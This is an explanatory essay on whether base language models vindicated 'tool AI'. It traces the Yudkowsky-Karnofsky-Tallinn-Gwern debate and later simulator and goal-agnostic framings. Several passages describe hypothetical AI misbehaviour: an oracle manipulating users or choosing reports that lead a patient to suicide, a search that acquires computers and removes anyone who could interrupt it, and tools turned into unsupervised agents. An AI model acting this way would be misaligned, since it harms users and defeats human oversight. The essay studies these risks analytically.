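# Base language models as non-agentic predictors, and whether they vindicated tool AI

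## What is a base model, and what do "tool", "oracle" and "agent" mean?

A base language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of documents to estimate what comes next in a given text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one as the first stage of making a chatbot, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Base models also interest people in AI safety because of an older debate. Between 2008 and 2016, writers on AI risk disagreed over whether a very capable AI could be a mere instrument with no goals of its own, or whether becoming capable would give it goals. Some later writers think base models settled the question in favour of the first view. Judging that claim requires understanding how these models produce text and how the participants used the words "agent", "tool" and "oracle", which have not always meant the same thing in this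 debate.

### From a prompt to a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, traces how a model processes the prompt "So long and thanks for". Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Common English words mostly get one token each. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

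The network takes in the tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. This is called next-token prediction, and these probabilities are the network's only output. To produce text, ordinary software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the end of the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17 and "our" 0.04. If the software then draws "the", the text reads "So long and thanks for all the". The probability of drawing "all" and then "the" was 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The software repeats these steps until it draws a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

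Whoever runs the model can change the draw without touching the network. The usual control is the temperature, τ, which reshapes each probability $p_i$ before sampling:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the four words above were the only options, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lower "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while a temperature of 2 would bring them closer together, at 0.35 and 0.15. Low temperatures produce predictable text, and high temperatures produce varied text that eventually stops making sense.

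The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the network predict each token in real documents from the tokens before it. They then adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the actual next token more probable. The documents supply the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

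Predicting the next word well is difficult. To correctly predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", a model has to have picked up some arithmetic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, gives a harder example: to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. This is why base models can do tasks like multiplication that nobody specifically trained them to do. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so whatever a model picks up from a prompt lasts only while that prompt is in its input.

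### The same question, two kinds of model

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. An assistant replies that the capital is Paris, but a base model might add more questions of the same kind, about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web.

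Lambert also shows real output from two models of the same size. Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush. It then continued with text that resembled a badly scraped web page, covering the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences and stopped. The base model could supply the fact but had no tendency to treat the prompt as a request.

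Sometimes a base model doesn't answer a request at all. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which OpenAI's GPT was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is quite a good prediction of how a document full of writing exercises would continue.

A user can get an answer from a base model by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer. The simplest way is to put "Q:" before a question and "A:" after it. Many web pages use this format, so after "Q: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:" the token "Charles" is very probable, followed by "Darwin". Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and co-workers made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 without changing any of the model's parameters. They put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request,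 and the model wrote the assistant's next line because that was the likely continuation of the transcript.

Small details of a prompt's format can change how a base model responds. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on how base models respond to harmful requests, reports that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when the prompt used the chat format made for its assistant version. The experimenters had to alter the format slightly, labelling the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model" and adding colons.

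### Post-training

Companies do this by training the base model further, rather than by relying on prompts. This further training is collectively called post-training, and Lambert divides it by method. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example dialogues that pair an instruction with a good response. In preference training, people or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the outputs that led to correct answers.

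Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, and changes only the training text. The other two methods grade a whole response on its quality, whether or not it appears in any document. This difference affects whether conclusions about base models apply to the finished product.

The amount of data and compute used in post-training varies widely. The published recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million example dialogues, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that made the third method famous, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that post-training compute has grown dramatically since.

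### Agent, tool and oracle

In the sense relevant to the debate over tool AI, an agent is a system that has preferences about future states of the world and chooses its actions for their consequences. Marks and colleagues define agency in almost the same way. For example, an agent that wanted a door open would push it and, if it was locked, look for a key.

The software industry uses "agent" more loosely. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act in the world by calling other programs. In Barolo's example, a user asks for today's weather in Vienna. The model cannot know the answer, but it can produce a line of structured text that names a weather service and a city. Software around the model, called scaffolding, reads that line, calls the service and pastes the result into the prompt, and the model continues from there. By repeating this loop many times, the system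 can search the web, write and run programs or place orders. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model is still predicting tokens, though some of those tokens trigger actions. A base model in such a loop would meet the industry's definition, but it would remain an open question whether it had any preferences about the world.

There is no agreed definition of "agent". *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, declines to choose one, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set looser conditions for agency in machines than anyone applies to people. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) adds another sense, in which an agent is someone who acts for another person's purposes, as an estate agent does.

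"Tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used it in a 2011 discussion and then in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or not. Karnofsky put the contrast as two short programs with the same first step. Given a fixed set of data $D$ and some quantity $P$ that the user cares about, such as a short journey time, both find the action that scores highest:

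$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \; P(A, D)$$

In the second step, an agent carries out $A^*$, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky held that a tool has no wants and that people therefore don't need to fear it will slant its answers to get its way.

A base model only partly fits Karnofsky's description of a tool. Like Google Maps, it scores possibilities and outputs the scores. But it scores continuations of a text by how likely they are, whereas Karnofsky's tool scores actions by how well they would serve the user.

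An oracle AI is one confined to answering questions. This definition doesn't specify how the AI works internally, and Karnofsky complained that existing discussions had assumed it was an agent. In one version, the oracle has aims hostile to people and its makers keep it contained. In the other, its makers have carefully designed it to want to answer helpfully. Because both versions of the oracle want something, Karnofsky insisted that his tool was a different proposal.

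### Goals, autonomy and danger

Arguments about tools and agents tend to conflate whether a system has goals, whether it acts without a person in between, and whether it is dangerous. Karnofsky's definition is an example. His two programs differ only in the second step, where one waits for a person and the other does not, but he claims the tool is safe because it has no wants. A system that only displays recommendations could still have chosen them to steer the reader.

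It is hard to say which systems have goals, because we can describe almost anything as pursuing one. Karnofsky concedes that one could fit a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, to the behaviour of Google Maps. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* suggested that Google Maps has only the goal of arranging pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. It is therefore useful to ask what a system's preferences are about. If they concern only its own output, they give it no reason to change the world.

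Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the extent to which goal-directed behaviour goes on without direct human intervention. It depends on a system's surroundings at least as much as on the system. A language model has no autonomy when a person reads its output and decides what to do, but the same model has a lot when scaffolding executes each command as it appears. A system can also be autonomous without having goals in any strong sense, such as wanting something. One commenter on Karnofsky's critique mentioned scripts that check whether a server is running and send an email if it is not, and such scripts can run all night unattended.

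Neither of these automatically makes a system dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger is greatest when a system combines intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. In their view, weakening any one of the three lowers the risk, and they propose building a highly intelligent predictor without goals. Even a predictor without goals could do damage, they note, because publishing an election forecast can change how people vote. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle with goals might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, and that a person with bad intentions could use even a perfectly safe one to do harm.

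### The dispute

Early critics of tool and oracle AI doubted that a system could be both very capable and free of goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in 2008 that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. People who believe base models vindicated tool AI reply that these models have no goals, yet can write, translate and do mathematics, all of which they learned by being trained to predict text. One objection is that even if the predictor has no goals, it can portray characters, human or artificial, who have many goals and plan to achieve them. Another is that hardly anyone uses a base model. Companies sell models that have been through post-training, often run inside scaffolding, and may have acquired goals that the base model lacked.

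## What did early critics of tool and oracle AI say would happen?

The early critics made several claims, some about how thinking works and others about what people would choose to build. They were much surer of some than of others. Whether base models proved them wrong therefore depends on the claim.

### Goals for thinking

The earliest of the main texts is *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post about proposals for making AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote that people kept reinventing the oracle, usually starting with the claim that an AI that only answers questions needs no goals. He replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". An oracle has to choose what to find out, extract what matters from its data and pick an answer from all those it could give. He thought it would also have to improve its own code to become very intelligent. Almost every random arrangement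 of a computer's memory would fail at these tasks, so something has to steer the machine towards the few that succeed. He called this steering optimisation pressure. He concluded that the goal of answering questions would give rise to others, such as acquiring information.

Yudkowsky compared an oracle answering questions to a person telling someone the time. Saying "7:30" doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the speaker wanted to answer, and could do so only because they had bought a watch and had learned as an infant to turn their head. He argued that people who imagine an oracle leave out this background, so they think it could answer questions without wanting anything.

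The argument uses "goal" in two senses. A system can have a goal in the sense that its outputs hit a small target, as a chess program's moves do, or in the stronger sense that makes it an agent. Yudkowsky thought this distinction mattered little. One could quibble about terminology, he wrote, but the optimisation pressure had to be there and had to be very powerful. The distinction matters a lot for base models, because the pressure could come from training and leave a finished system that has no preferences about the world. But optimisation can also produce a system with drives of its own, and Yudkowsky's example was humans, whom natural selection optimised only for replicating themselves.

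He said that it would be very hard to build an oracle that did nothing except answer questions in the way its programmers meant, though he did not say it was impossible. Someone had suggested giving the AI an infinite penalty for affecting the world in any way other than through its answers. But even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, so every option would carry the infinite penalty and the rule would give the AI no basis for choosing among them.

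### A passive predictor

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came closer than anyone else to describing a base model. He proposed a system that merges incoming data into one huge probability distribution, which people would use to look up how probable one event is given another. He compared it to GZIP, a file compression program, since compressing data well amounts to predicting it. The system would update its distribution and halt. Legg saw no reason for it to seek more computing power or want anything at all, though he accepted that people could do dangerous things with it.

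Another commenter objected that forming accurate beliefs is a goal like any other and leads to the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Yudkowsky declined to call such a device impossible, but he argued that a superintelligent predictor would have to find programs that describe the world and then run them. To predict what a typical hostile AI would do, it might have to run one inside its own model. A search for programs that predict well might also find one that contained an AI with its own aims.

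Legg answered that he meant something much simpler, closer to a standard statistical method for predicting sequences, with enormous amounts of data and hardware. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said that if not, it fell well short of an oracle. Legg guessed that the simplest version could not, although a more elaborate one might approximate their effect on its predictions. (A base model can recite Newton's laws because its training documents contain them, which is not the feat Yudkowsky had in mind.)

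Yudkowsky said he was "extremely doubtful" that a superintelligence could be passively safe in any form. A harmless predictor with roughly human abilities wouldn't contradict this, though it would count against the broader argument that any system needs goals to think.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky developed his alternative in 2011, in a phone call and a series of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. In the exchange, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish, Karnofsky wrote the tool out as a short program. It first turns the user's request into a utility function $U$. It then goes through a fixed list of actions $\mathcal{A}$. For each action $a$, a prediction function $f$ works out from a fixed body of data $D$ what would happen, and $U$ scores the outcome. The program keeps the action with the highest score:

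$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

The last line reports $a^*$ to the user.

Only $f$ had to do something that people and computers could not yet do. Karnofsky expected researchers to work out how humans make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware with more data. When he asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him, Tallinn chose $f$, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. A function able to predict anything might need powerful processes inside it, and nobody had shown that these would be free of side effects. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without carrying them out, and that $f$ was just a calculation.

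He doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because it would need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. He pointed out that most superhuman software had come from people writing the right algorithm themselves. Base models came from learning to predict a vast amount of human writing, a third method that neither man raised when they discussed how $f$ might arise.

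In May 2012, Karnofsky put the case for tool AI to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. His main evidence was that nearly all existing software ran as a tool or easily could, and that it kept becoming more capable in surprising new areas. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidates with a score for each. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. If programmers could separate those steps from the execution, they could leave the execution out.

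Karnofsky answered the objections he had heard. Some people said a tool would have to go out and collect data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and report what further data would help. Others expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote itself, which they thought would inevitably produce an agent. He thought such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. He also considered the possibility that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He argued that anyone that reckless would ignore the Institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This argument addresses what the Institute should work on, but not how likely such a race is.

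He complained that the Institute seemed to assume that AGI would be an agent. People had often referred him to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for an argument that AGI would have certain goals, but the paper's introduction defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 with four main points, none of which was that thinking requires goals. He first addressed Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool would make the Institute's work irrelevant. He said most of that work would carry over because a tool and an agent would be similar inside. For example, both would need a predictive model of the world and a way to pick out the user within it. He added that building a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement seemed unlikely, but not impossible. This is weaker than his 2008 claim, and it concerns whether an AI rewrites itself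 rather than whether it has goals.

His next point was that "just make suggestions" is simple in English and hard to specify in mathematics. He counted four "magical" components in Karnofsky's program, meaning parts whose workings nobody had explained:

- a component that understands what the user wants
- a model of the world good enough to foresee the consequences of actions
- a planner that finds a good action without checking every possible one
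- a component that explains the result to the user

The planner is necessary because no computer could go through every action, as Karnofsky's program does. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard this planning is. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody could have found those solutions with the brain's own planning method, so people had to invent a better algorithm and run it on computers. An oracle that outdid them would therefore have to do original computer science and write its own code. Copying human prediction onto faster hardware would not be enough.

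An oracle's results would also be hard to explain. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If an oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a cancer treatment, people would likewise have to take its answer on faith. If its designers responded by scoring it on how well users understood its predictions, they would create new problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, so the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

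This can happen only if the program chooses its report by predicting how the user will react. Karnofsky's tool simply displayed the action it had chosen. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about whether this display would still be useful once the plans became too complicated for anyone to check. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't, and that designers would end up optimising the explanation as well.

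He also denied that tools were the obvious default. Many prominent thinkers, including the computer scientists John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and the novelist Isaac Asimov, had considered what to do about AI, and none had settled on Karnofsky's idea. Most software also acts without waiting for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky suggested that people overestimate the share of software that gives advice because that is the software they notice. These examples show that software can act autonomously, but they are poor evidence that capable programs will have goals.

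Finally, he argued that judging which designs are safer is a job for full-time specialists. He had himself made little progress on working out exactly how much safety people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestions, a question central to Karnofsky's proposal.

### Danger from a system that only answers

At about the same time, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford analysed methods of controlling oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They found considerable difficulties even with this restricted kind of AI, and thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky criticised the paper, among other discussions, for assuming that the AI would be an agent, so its findings might not apply to his tool AI.

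*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Nick Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that software nobody designed as an agent could still behave like one. A programmer might give the software a criterion for success and leave it to search for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may first plan how to search, and the plan that best meets the criterion might begin by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom said that the apparent safety of tools "may be illusory", and that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria it was following.

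The possibility Bostrom described depends on a powerful search for whatever satisfies a criterion, so his warning applies to a text predictor only if training produces such a search inside it.

### From tool to agent

Tallinn argued that even if the tool itself were harmless, someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked the oracle what to do and then did it. In his example, the program asks which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. Today's developers would call such a program scaffolding. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy to build, though he worried more about a person using the tool to take control of the world. In their emails, Tallinn also predicted that competing groups with such tools would each cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

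Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position as a probability of at least 99% that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after considering further evidence. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's estimate covers all three conditions together, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought it was that the first AGI would be a tool.

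Kaj Sotala, commenting on *Dreams of Friendliness* in 2008, argued that competing companies or nations would gain by removing slow humans from their decisions. In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, a reader quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed to autopilots and guided missiles and predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions as computers improved. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, noted that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If its controller asks for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

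The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case in 2016. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he applied Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for a share $h$ of the time each decision takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

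However fast the machine gets, $S$ cannot exceed $1/h$. If the reviewer accounts for half of the original time, the process can at most double in speed. As the machine improves, the reviewer takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the gain from removing the reviewer grows.

The human may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern reports, players were increasingly losing through human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. He thought law and fear of disaster might slow the move from tools to agents, but that there would always be pressure to make it. Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing in 2019 that specialised tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

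Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also just answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should perform at least as well as a tool. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This supports Gwern's claim that acting helps a system learn, but it also shows that prediction alone had produced a strong player. A capable base model is therefore compatible with his argument, which implies only that training by trial and error could improve it.

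### Imitating humans

By 2018 Yudkowsky was considering systems trained to imitate people. He discussed them in comments on a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to combine many copies of a weak but well-behaved AI into a more capable one. Yudkowsky was especially interested in the proposal's idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, and would avoid the usual dangers of training an AI to maximise a reward.

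He doubted that anyone could get an exact imitation safely. He argued that imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that could beat the Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar could not tell from his. He thought an AI able to learn a perfect imitation of a human would have to be a superintelligence, so its makers would already face the danger they were trying to avoid. He expected that it would take a very powerful AI to imitate even someone with an IQ of 90 for a day closely enough to keep their intelligence and good character.

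The safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise identical. But a copy known only to pass for a human in conversation might have any harmful property that people can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan did not rely on it.

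These comments apply to base models more closely than anything in the 2012 debate does, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what human writers wrote. But Yudkowsky was discussing what people could guarantee about such a system. He did not predict that a moderately capable imitator would behave badly, so a well-behaved one does not refute him.

### Four separate claims

The criticisms contain four claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Legg's passive predictor, for example, was meant to have no goals, but he agreed that people could use it dangerously or modify it to collect its own data. A capable base model without goals would be strong evidence against the claim that thought requires goals, but no evidence against Gwern's prediction that companies would turn such a system into an agent. Yudkowsky still links capability to agency. *Aren't AIs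 just tools?*, on the website for his book with Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as training makes them more effective.

| Claim | Who held it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Capable thought requires goals | Yudkowsky, in *Dreams of Friendliness* | He stated it flatly in 2008, with "goal" broad enough to include any strong optimisation. He did not rule out an oracle, and did not make this a main point in 2012. |
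| A tool would still be dangerous | Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Bostrom; Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles, in *Thinking inside the box* | They were confident that the danger was real, but mostly described what could go wrong rather than what would. Karnofsky agreed that people could misuse a tool. |
| Tools are not the default path | Yudkowsky in 2012; Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | Yudkowsky denied that tools were the obvious choice and thought a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement unlikely but not impossible. Tallinn gave Karnofsky's whole scenario less than 10%. |
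| Tools will be turned into agents | Sotala and Tallinn; Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*; Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Gwern was firm about the pressure and allowed for delays. Tallinn thought the conversion trivial. Armstrong argued only that a tool might recommend it. |

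## How does the argument that base models vindicated tool AI run?

The vindication argument targets the claim that capable thought requires goals. It has no standard text. Its parts lie scattered across blog posts and comment threads from 2019 onwards, and some of the people who supplied a part would reject the whole. The version below is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Early critics of tool and oracle AI held that an AI with general capability would have goals of its own.
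2. Pretraining has produced base models with general capability.
3. Base models have no goals of their own.
4. So the critics were wrong to think that general capability brings goals with it.

The argument uses base models as a counterexample. If the critics meant that every generally capable system has goals, one such system without goals refutes the claim. If they meant that such systems usually have goals, or that goals appear at some level of intelligence beyond that of base models, then base models are evidence against the claim but don't refute it.

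### What the critics believed

The first premise draws heavily on Karnofsky's reading of the critics. In the text reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that the closest thing he had seen to a public discussion of tool AI was Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about needing goals in order to think. He found the remark vague, and it didn't explain why a powerful optimisation process couldn't run as a tool.

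The premise is fair to Yudkowsky's 2008 post, but he may no longer have held that view by 2012. One reader of Karnofsky's critique suggested that the Singularity Institute try to prove mathematically that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't believe this was true. He thought a tool that went wrong would look much like an agent that went wrong, because in both cases the designers would have misjudged what their mathematics would do. He also declined to rule out that tools were somewhat safer.

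### Capability without agency

Few people expected text prediction to lead to general capability. "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", a 2016 paper from Google, presented better models as valuable mainly because they improved things like speech recognition and translation. In 2019, after OpenAI released GPT-2, a forum user called Gurkenglas suggested that its successors might lead to superintelligence without automatically producing a system that maximises some quantity. This short post outlined the second and third premises.

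The computer scientist Boaz Barak developed the idea in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) through an analogy with physical strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. He proposed that a GPT model similarly adds to its user's intelligence without being an agent itself. He wrote that, until recently, it would have been hard to imagine a system that was more intelligent than humans but lacked agency.

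Barak's main evidence was that developers use the vast majority of their computing power to train the model to continue text. Replying to a critic, he added that nobody could take trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. This is a good argument that the model's capability comes from predicting text, but it doesn't show that the finished product has no goals, since a small amount of further training might add them. Barak accepted that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even a prompt could turn GPT into an agent. He expected this to produce many competing agents that drew on the same model, which he thought might be no safer than a single dominant agent.

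JP Addison came close to stating the conclusion in a discussion that West (2023) started with *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison, who would have expected that much generality to require agency. Addison was judging GPT-4, which could pass a law school admission test but needed a lot of coaxing from evaluators to do things that required rudimentary agency. GPT-4 had been through post-training, so this was indirect evidence about base models. Oliver Habryka disagreed with the description because, he said, the models were predicting humans, and humans are pretty agentic.

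Several later writers defend a broader version of the third premise. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that our intuitions about intelligence come from evolved minds, and that AI differs from them in ways that change what we should expect by default. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who cites Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and include self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Boudry adds that a language model will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything. This point is weak, because a program that nobody is running does nothing, whatever its goals. Lance Fortnow's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all. All three are writing about AI systems in general.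 If they are right, base models have no goals, but showing that base models have no goals wouldn't prove them right about other systems.

### Neither agent, oracle nor tool

The most influential case for the third premise is an essay on simulators that janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published in September 2022. This was before ChatGPT, and janus had worked mostly with GPT-3. In the essay, janus uses "GPT" for any model of this type trained to predict the next token, and argues that GPT doesn't belong in any of the categories people had used for advanced AI.

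In the usual picture of an agent, training gives a system an objective that it then pursues, so the trained network and the agent are the same thing. With GPT, they are different things. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler, GPT will work out whom to bribe and how to get a visa, but it would just as readily write a character with the opposite aims, or make the smuggler's plan fail for the sake of the story. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point soon after GPT-3's release, comparing it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

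In janus's terms, the network is a simulator, and the characters and processes in its text are simulacra. The network is like the laws of physics, and a character is like a student taking an exam. The laws govern everything the student does, but if the student fails, nobody would say that the laws failed. On this view, knowledge, beliefs and goals that appear in the text belong to a simulacrum and may vanish when the prompt changes.

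Gwern had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus saw no reason to suppose there was such an agent. If GPT wanted to predict text accurately, we should expect it to steer towards text that was easier to predict, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. janus had seen no evidence of an agent like this, and argued that training gives GPT no incentive to behave in these ways. The argument assumes that training has produced a predictor, and not something with other aims that happens to predict well.

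GPT is not an oracle either, because an oracle is supposed to give true answers. GPT's training rewards it for matching human text, and a model that could only produce truths would be bad at fiction and at imitating celebrities on Twitter. A wrong answer from GPT may therefore show only that the prompt called for one. One user got GPT-3 to answer correctly by telling it to simulate a super-smart version of itself. janus also pointed out that an oracle's job ends with its answer, whereas GPT's output can become its next input, which lets it run a process of any length.

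janus defined tools as systems optimised for a specific task, such as Google Maps, and GPT was not optimised for one. People can use GPT as a tool by finding a prompt that brings out that behaviour, but they can use it as an agent or an oracle in the same way. janus's definition is narrower than Karnofsky's, since his tool was meant to be a *general* intelligence. GPT's generality is therefore no reason to deny it Karnofsky's label, though there are other reasons. The essay supports the premise that base models have no goals, but janus was arguing for a new category, not for classifying GPT as a tool.

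Scott Alexander brought these ideas to a wider audience on his blog in January 2023. He argued that GPT was none of the three designs that the early writers had discussed: agents, oracles and "genies", which carry out orders. To show why it wasn't an agent, he imagined a person who had to predict the text of a particular manuscript. That person might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask for the text. GPT wouldn't try this, even though ChatGPT could probably explain how to make the call. Alexander expected this to remain true however good GPT became at prediction.

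Alexander had never been sure whether to take Bostrom's worries about oracles seriously. In one of them, an oracle reduces the universe to uniform goo so that "uniform goo" is the right answer to every question. He concluded that GPT "just genuinely isn't an agent", which removes the motive in that story. But he didn't say the early writers had been refuted, and he listed ways GPT could still be dangerous. For example, someone who asks for the best way to get paperclips might get a program that pursues them regardless of the harm, and foolishly run it. He thought it was probably good to have a non-agentic AI like this, perhaps as a defence against agents, and remarked that this repeated Drexler's argument for tool AI.

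### Goal-agnostic systems

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer porby made the third premise more precise by defining a goal-agnostic system as one that cannot be described as having *unconditional* preferences about the state of the outside world. Its preferences, if it has any, concern only how it maps inputs to outputs. porby also required that dangerous behaviour have a negligible probability by default.

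To show why the second requirement is necessary, porby imagined a box containing two programs and a switch that selects between them. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot produces whatever output would lead to the worst possible outcome. The box as a whole has no unconditional preferences about the world, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. A base model is like a box whose switch has one position for every possible prompt. porby used $10^{500}$ positions as an illustrative figure, with DevilBot at only one of them, so someone would have to search for DevilBot to select it.

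This means that a goal-agnostic system can produce a system that has goals. porby compared it to a thermostat, which has no preferred temperature until someone sets it to 72°F. A base model given the record of a chess game between experts will choose moves that tend to win, and porby was willing to say that this player has preferences about the board. The benefit is that a goal-agnostic system does harm only if people make it do so, whereas a powerful optimiser with a badly chosen goal will do harm unless people stop it.

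porby was more willing than janus to use the old label. In a separate comment, porby wrote that training on human feedback might make a model break the strict definition, but that the result was still close enough for "tool" to feel like the right word.

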